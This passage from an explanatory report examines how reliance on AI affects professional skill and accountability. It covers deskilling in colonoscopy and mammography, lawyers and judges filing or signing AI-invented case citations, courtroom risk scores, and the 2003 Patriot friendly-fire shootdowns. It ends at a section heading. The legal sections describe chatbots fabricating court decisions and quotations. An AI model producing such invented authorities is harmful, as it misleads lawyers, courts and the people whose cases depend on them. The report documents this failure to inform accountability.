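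The decline was very uneven. The detection rate of the five women doctors, who did about a quarter of the examinations, fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. One centre's rate fell 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large drops at the best centres. It explains the overall decline less well, because rates at the low-scoring centres should then have risen, but they fell slightly.

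In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation. Doctors who can rely on the AI's boxes may give less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about what they find. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. This is possible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else. In a letter published alongside, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. They suspect that doctors are "looking for AI markings and not for polyps".

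The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a commentary by Omer Ahmad, who called the Polish results "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". This claim was premature, because doctors who had kept their skill but were looking less carefully would have produced the same numbers. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues more cautiously described their study as a way of generating hypotheses.

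### Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline at a Japanese centre that had put the software in half of its examination rooms. From 2021 to 2023, they followed doctors (53, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026)) who worked both with and without it. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running total of the difference between the doctors' actual and expected results. In examinations without the software, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

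The doctors could have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, welcomes the results but notes that the team included developers of the software and that none of the doctors were beginners. It wrongly describes the decline in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

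Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point to a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where the rate of invasive cancers was more than twice as high in the group examined without the software. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues give the figures as 31 cancers (1.8%) without the software and 16 (0.7%) with it. Henry and East suggest that the software's boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

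The first of these percentages can't be a share of the patients, because 31 out of 2,356 is 1.3%. Both are probably shares of all the growths doctors found. Finding more small growths lowers the share of serious ones, even if doctors miss no serious ones. The counts are a fairer comparison. A split as uneven as 31 to 16 would happen by chance about one time in 25, and the numbers of high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, were similar at 79 and 72. The cancers were also about 2 centimetres across on average, which makes them hard to overlook. Okumura and colleagues think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that nobody recorded, and this seems more likely than distraction. Distraction should still be tested properly, though. In a randomised trial of 1,373 patients described in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, doctors found advanced adenomas in 5.5% of patients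 with the software and 7.6% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics. The doctors worked in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away altogether. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

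| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found clearly more with the software. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The 36.3% mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations rather than a lasting gain. Three doctors who had started with below-average rates did 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase, but only 56 of the 476 in the last. The apparent gain almost vanished when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors.

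This is the best evidence so far against a lasting loss, but it doesn't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The study didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less careful doctor is most likely to miss. The experienced doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

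At least three studies, from Poland, Japan and Norway, have direct evidence on whether clinicians lose unaided skill after using AI, and only one of them found a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, reports finding direct evidence only in the Polish study, which understates the research. The review's criteria admit studies of how doctors perform without AI after using it, and the Japanese and Norwegian results were both in print before Sánchez searched for studies in July and August 2026. Sánchez selected the studies alone and warns that the review describes only what the search retrieved.

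### Lost skill or less effort?

The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may therefore disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. We would expect this if the Polish doctors were looking less carefully on days without the software. But a lost skill that came back quickly would produce much the same pattern, because Pedersen and colleagues averaged over the whole last phase. If a doctor did badly in her first 20 examinations without the software and then recovered, her average over 200 would barely change.

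The Polish doctors' schedule is a better reason to doubt that they had lost skill. Deskilling is supposed to come from lack of practice, but they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software, 648 in about three months compared with 795 before it was introduced. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to lose enough skill on that schedule to reduce their detection rate by a fifth. Lower effort, a heavier workload and a change in patients all seem more likely explanations.

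Attention can change faster than skill. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* describes 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. With the software, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three examinations of the day, but only 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. A drop within a single day is too fast to be a loss of skill, and doctors probably respond less to the software's boxes after seeing many of them. This drop happened with the software on, so it doesn't explain why the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with it off.

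Doctors do most of their searching as they withdraw the camera, so the time this takes is a rough measure of effort. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which would have helped a great deal in distinguishing lower effort from lost skill. Lower effort would be the natural explanation if the Polish doctors had begun to withdraw the camera faster, while lost skill would be more plausible if they had taken just as long and found less. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI. To separate the two explanations, such trials should record withdrawal time and continue after the software has been permanently removed.

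Never-skilling is even harder to study. After adjustment for individual differences, the less experienced Norwegian doctors were hardly better at unaided detection in the last phase than in the first, about 17 months earlier. The software may have kept them from learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may already have reached that point. The study had no comparison group that worked without the software over the same months.

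Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six doctors after training and reported better colonoscopy results for those who had trained with AI. This is the opposite of never-skilling, but with only six doctors, a couple of talented ones could account for the difference. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials that compare what trainees find with the software on and off, so it doesn't show how well they have learned to work alone.

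No study has yet shown a lasting loss of skill among doctors who use AI. One contested finding suggests that they do worse on days without it, and there is hardly any evidence about people who learn with it from the start. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient whether her doctor has lost skill or just looked less carefully, but the cause matters for blame and for what a hospital should do. A doctor can decide to look more carefully, but she can't recover a lost skill by deciding to, and she may not know that she has lost it.

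### Results with AI switched on

A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill if doctors find much more with the software on and it is nearly always on. The largest study of this, Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for American veterans. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites randomly selected to receive the software, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 comparison sites. The comparison sites make this much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, because anything that affected all the hospitals would show up in both groups. Among doctors whose rate started below 40%, 55% of those with the software reached 40% or more, compared with 20% of those without it.

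The gain did not depend on how long ago the doctors had qualified. Two randomised trials appear to conflict with this, but trials of their size can easily miss a gain of 4 points. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes one with 914 German patients, in which doctors who had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies got no measurable benefit. In the other, with 1,373 patients, the rates were 54.7% with the software and 53.9% without. The American study's 22% increase in the odds of finding an adenoma lies within the larger trial's confidence interval, which runs from a 17% decrease to a 30% increase, so the results are compatible.

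The veterans' study didn't test how well the doctors performed without the software. An editorial published with it warned that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their lack of skill until it was taken away. A hospital that saw its detection rate rise by 4 points would have no reason to suspect that its trainees lacked skill.

The evidence that AI helps is stronger in mammography. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez summarises the results, the last of which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026. With AI support, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 under standard reading. They caught 80.5% of cancers at screening instead of 73.8%, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, often because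 a radiologist had missed something, were slightly less common, though that difference could be due to chance.

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. That is a large part of the appeal for hospitals with too few radiologists, but it also means less practice, unless each radiologist uses the time to read more women's mammograms. The trial's published outcomes don't include how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI afterwards. Several years of reading this way could affect their skill quite differently from three months of using AI that draws boxes around polyps.

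Advice about a whole diagnosis has been less useful. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases in a trial of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a box that marks a spot is easy to check because the doctor can look there, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. If so, better models may not help doctors much unless their answers are also easier to check.

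### When the software is wrong

Unaided skill matters most when the AI makes a mistake. Dratsch and colleagues showed in 2023 how badly clinicians can perform when this happens. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
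|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment exaggerates the danger in practice, because its software was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, more often than real screening software, and no patient's health depended on the answers. In another experiment, physicians followed bad advice about as readily whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert, so part of the problem is how people take advice in general.

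In a newer study, ten British radiologists read 60 mammography examinations with and without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was there, which is the same error made by the radiologist who glanced too quickly at the area near the heart. This was not lost skill, because the same people did much worse on the same images within a single experiment. The result supports the idea that people look less carefully when they expect a machine to do some of the looking.

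Training doesn't reliably prevent clinicians from being misled by incorrect AI advice. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI could consult a language model about six cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Everyone had taken the course, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it.

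### Who answers for a missed adenoma?

The law has mostly not adapted to clinicians working with AI. According to Sánchez, a doctor is negligent under malpractice law if she departs from the customary standard of care. Using AI is not yet customary in most of medicine, so a doctor isn't negligent merely because she works without it. If she does use it, she may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if she rejects a correct one.

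Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The regulator of British doctors has also received complaints about doctors misusing AI. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to have a reason besides the fact that the system produced it. A doctor can follow this advice only if she can judge the image herself, which requires the unaided skill that AI may weaken.

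Hospitals in many countries have to pay for the negligence of the doctors they employ, and they can also be at fault for choosing unsuitable software or leaving too little time to use it. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. Under it, a patient suing a manufacturer has to show that the software was defective and caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

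These rules work less well for a gradual decline in unaided performance than for an identifiable mistake by a machine or a person. Suppose a doctor misses an adenoma while the software is off, and the patient later develops cancer. It is hard to call the software defective when it was not running, although the manufacturer might be at fault if it knew of the risk to doctors' skill and gave no warning. If all the doctors at the hospital now find adenomas in 22% of patients instead of 28%, this doctor is no worse than her colleagues, and a standard of care based on customary practice may excuse her. The patient would also struggle to prove that the software contributed to the missed adenoma, because doctors missed adenomas before they had AI.

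A hospital has a much weaker excuse than an individual doctor for not noticing a loss of skill. A doctor does too few examinations to notice a change of a few percentage points in her own detection rate. The hospital decides when the software is on, and it can compare its doctors' unaided detection rates before and after installation, as the Polish centres did. Since Budzyń and colleagues published that comparison in August 2025, a hospital that uses such software and never makes its own comparison would find it hard to argue that it could not have known of the risk.

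## What happens when lawyers and judges rely on AI?

Lawyers were warned about AI earlier and more plainly than hospitals were. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers and their firm for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Courts have since dealt with similar mistakes in about 2,000 more cases.

### Invented cases

In the New York case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find several of the decisions that the passenger's lawyers had cited, so the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered copies. According to *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment on the same problem, one of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT to summarise the decisions instead of looking for them, and gave the court the results. This had the same flaw as asking the benefits software whether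 its own recommendation is right, since a program that has invented a case can also invent a summary of it.

In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over what they file. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the two lawyers and their firm also had to write to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

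Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on a hallucination, which is plausible but false material produced by an AI system. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal software. That is about three new cases a day in the second half of 2025 and five a day in 2026.

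These numbers don't measure how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list isn't meant to cover all use of AI in court. It also includes people who represent themselves, and it can't include errors that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may be due to courts getting better at spotting fake citations.

Specialised legal tools look up real sources before they answer, but they have not eliminated hallucinations. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The versions tested are now old, but LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 federal appeals court decision about errors in a brief a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw.

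### Who has to check what

The English judgment covers two cases. In the first, a homeless man wanted his local council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that don't exist and wrote that the council was required to house him, although the statute says only that it "may". When the council's lawyer said he couldn't find the cases, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". The law centre representing the man sent the reply after changing "I" to "we".

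In the second case, a man was suing a bank for £89.4 million. He did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that don't exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application.

The High Court looked separately at what each person had done:

| Person | What they did | What the court decided |
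|---|---|---|
| Trainee barrister | Wrote and signed the document that cited five invented cases | It referred her to her regulator. Her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but it chose not to start them. |
| Paralegal at the law centre | Passed on messages and followed her supervisor's instructions | She was not at fault in any way. |
| Supervising solicitor | Approved the dismissive reply after a clear warning | His response was inadequate, and it referred him to his regulator. |
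| Client suing the bank | Did the research and trusted it completely | His mistakes did not excuse his lawyers. |
| Client's solicitor | Filed the research without checking it | It referred him to his regulator for a "lamentable failure". |
| Barrister who advised the client's side | Saw the material but did not file it | It had too little reason to refer him. |

The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the official law reports, before using them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. The judges compared this duty to that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. They said that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure their colleagues check, and that courts will in future ask whether they took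 those steps.

In both countries, the person who signs a document answers for its content, however it was produced. An earlier judge in the housing case wrote that the barrister was responsible for her document "because she puts her name on it". She denied using AI, and he couldn't determine whether she had. He still ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, because the cases she cited didn't exist, wherever she had got them.

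What the signer knew affects the punishment. In English law, a lawyer who puts false material before a court is in contempt only if she knows it is false or doesn't honestly believe it is true. The court therefore ruled out contempt for the solicitor in the bank case, who had been careless but honest. Courts are in effect separating accountability, which comes with the signature, from culpability, which depends on knowledge and control.

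Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware ruling from November 2026. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Other American courts have been harsher. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who ended a case because of false citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

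### Does the signature rule need the extended mind?

The rule can be justified without any claims about minds. Courts can't look up every citation themselves, so they rely on lawyers to do it and need to know whom to ask when a citation turns out to be false.

If a chatbot can be part of its user's thinking, the best candidate in the English cases is the client suing the bank, because he had complete confidence in what he found, which is close to automatic endorsement. But the court directed its criticism at his solicitor, who may never have opened the AI tool. The rule therefore applies even to people whose minds the tool could not have been part of. It also makes lawyers responsible for a trainee's research, which people can accept without believing that the trainee is part of the supervisor's mind.

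The rule also forbids automatic endorsement, which is a condition for extended belief. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot enough to meet that condition would therefore breach her professional duty. The extended mind thesis could still be true, but courts don't need to decide whether it is to apply the rule.

The signature rule is fairer to lawyers than it would be to the radiologist who approves 900 results a day. A lawyer can usually check within minutes whether a cited case exists, without knowing how the chatbot works, and she can refuse to file the brief until she has checked.

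It takes longer to check that a real case supports a lawyer's claim about it. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes another Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which one side complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyers admitted revising it with AI, then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Someone has to read and understand the case to catch errors like these.

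Encountering fake citations may make people check more. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across fake citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Students who check more will also find more fakes, so the survey can't show which caused the other. John and colleagues also tested chatbots on Indian contract law. Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence 31.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for ChatGPT, so even confident answers need checking.

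### Quality and speed

Controlled experiments suggest that AI saves lawyers a lot of time, at least on short assignments, even if they have to check everything. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found that law students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

The next generation of tools improved quality too. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 law students six realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem before answering, and two with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives these results:

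| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six assignments | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all the students' work | 11 | 3 |

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool improved the drafting of a confidentiality agreement, and the evidence that they made the work more accurate was mixed. The 11 hallucinations amount to roughly one for every 23 pieces of work, as each condition had about 250 pieces. Students without AI made about as many such errors as those with Vincent AI, so lawyers who avoid AI still have to check their citations.

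Both tools are now well behind the best available. But *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (November 2026) finds that even current models that do well on single legal tasks cannot yet reliably complete demanding work with many steps. On one benchmark written by legal experts, no model met every criterion on any matter, so someone who can recognise subtle mistakes still has to read the result.

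### When the AI is taken away

One experiment has tested how people do legal work after losing access to AI. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, gave about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota four tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law:

1. Read five sources and write a memo that summarises the law, in up to 75 minutes. Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others worked without AI.
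2. Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory. Nobody had AI.
3. Write a second memo that applies the law to a client's situation, in up to an hour. Nobody had AI.
4. Revise the second memo in 20 minutes. Everyone had AI.

The students who had used AI for the first memo did better at the third task, although Bednar and colleagues had expected them to do worse because they would have thought less about the sources. Their first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they also wrote better second memos without AI. Their answers from memory showed no loss of understanding.

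In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains that the AI group's advantage on the second memo disappeared once they accounted for the quality of the first. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the law, and that they kept this understanding when they no longer had AI. But Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that students could consult their first memo while writing the second. The AI group therefore had better notes, written with AI's help, and some of its advantage may have come from them. The questions students answered from memory are a better test of unaided performance, and the safest conclusion from those is that AI did no harm.

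A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the students without AI to absorb the material properly. Schwarcz replied that the sources came to only 12 pages and that these students used 69 minutes on average. That average is weak evidence that they had enough time, since people who are short of time also use nearly all of it. The students with AI had been told to check its summary against the sources and ask it follow-up questions. Someone who simply pasted in the answer might have learned much less.

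In the final task, AI improved the weaker memos and made the stronger ones worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted small wording changes that made their analysis less precise, though he calls this speculation. Chance could explain part of the pattern, as it could for the large drops at the best Polish colonoscopy centres. Everyone used AI for the revision, so there is no comparison group for estimating how much was due to chance.

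The experiment lasted about three hours, so it can't show whether lawyers lose skill over years of using AI (deskilling). Schwarcz says there is no data on this yet, but he still considers it a big risk. Junior lawyers may also fail to develop the skill in the first place (never-skilling). Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer*, points out that a junior lawyer who reviews AI drafts needs the judgement that lawyers have traditionally gained by writing drafts and making mistakes. This is plausible, but the Minnesota students had already had at least a year of law school, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on beginners.

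### Judges who sign what AI wrote

Courts have their own reasons to want AI. In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts request up to 30,000 default judgments a year, which are rulings in their favour because the person they sued never responded. Court lawyers have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of them and awarded less money in another 10%.

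Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the original documents. They asked 66 law students to review cases, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, students were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which is unusual for people working with AI, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Students followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

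The highlighted passages probably helped a good deal, because checking a date on a marked page is quicker than searching 55 pages for it. But the students had ten minutes for each case, not four, and court staff with less time might check fewer of the highlights. The trial also left out the judge, who relies on what the staff have found.

Judges have signed orders containing AI errors. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes, including invented quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity in drafting. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual checks.

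In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently written the order, as lawyers for the winning side often do in American courts. An appeals court cancelled the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500.

Under the signature rule, the judge is responsible for each of these orders, no matter who drafted them. Under their guidance, English judges should likewise check anything an AI tool provides before relying on it. But a lawyer who files an invented case risks a fine or the end of her career, whereas a judge who signs an order citing one mainly risks having to withdraw the order. The people affected also have to notice the error, which is hard without a lawyer.

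Some judges now openly use AI to draft opinions. In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether a machine's rulings would have the authority of law even if it reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. Someone who thinks this authority comes from the judge's office could say yes, provided the judge adopts the ruling. But a judge who hasn't read the draft closely enough to notice an invented case has hardly adopted its reasoning.

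### Who decides when a judge adopts a score?

Long before chatbots, American judges were using software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime or fail to return to court. The best-known dispute over such software reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the program's maker kept its method secret.

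In *State v. Loomis*, the court allowed judges to consider software-generated risk scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must have independent reasons for the sentence and must receive a written warning about the software's limits. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this, though it is hard for anyone to know this after seeing the score. If he was right, he decided the sentence alone and the score had no effect on it.

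Research that predates current AI found that judges often depart from risk scores. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider these scores in bail decisions and made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. The economist and law professor Megan Stevenson found that this led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

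Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a different pattern in Virginia, where judges used risk scores in sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the program rated as high risks because young people reoffend more often. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the judges tracked a moral reason that the score did not.

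In a 2023 study of bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. A judge who overrides the algorithm has clearly made the decision herself, but it may be a worse decision.

Comparing defendants just above and just below a cutoff can show roughly how much a risk score influences judges. Suppose a program labels defendants "high risk" at 8 points or more. Defendants with 8 points should be only slightly more dangerous than those with 7. If those with 8 points get much longer sentences, the label is determining a large part of the outcome, whatever the judges say about their reasoning. The EU's Court of Justice similarly asked how strongly lenders drew on SCHUFA's credit scores.

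Even with such a result, the judge, not the program, would have passed sentence. She chose to rely on the program and is accountable for the sentence she signs. But the developers chose what raises a score and which scores count as "high risk," and the state chose to give judges the scores. If the scoring method is secret, the judge can explain why she trusted a score but not how the program calculated it.

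A judge also can't check a risk score the way a lawyer checks a citation. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but a prediction that a man will commit another crime may never be tested, because if the judge sends him to prison, nobody will find out what he would have done outside. Only a study of many defendants can show whether the scores are reliable, and no judge can carry one out during a hearing. That responsibility falls on the developers and the officials who bought the program.

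## Who decides when soldiers act on machine recommendations?

A judge can adjourn a hearing to think about a risk score, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot battery had about a minute to decide whether to trust their computer. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. It followed rules written by engineers, so it was not AI in the modern sense, but official inquiries examined its failures unusually closely. In less than two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people.

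### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many contributing causes. Engineers had based the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on models from all over the world, and the criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query, which all coalition aircraft used.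 The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its operators knew little about what else was in the sky.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

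Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed on 2 April. According to him, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

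The official summary differs on one important point. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary also says that reports from two batteries made everyone more confident that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can go wrong in the same way.

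Trusting the system had worked well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that they had certainly or probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. If it mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. In the actual war, two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

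The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic system with operators who trusted it suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

More control helps only if the crew can use it. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control. He warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. After its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead gave its crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them. The general in charge of the air defence centre later described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley has an interest in showing that he was right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board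 agree with him that crews had learned to trust the system too much.

### Nobody was punished

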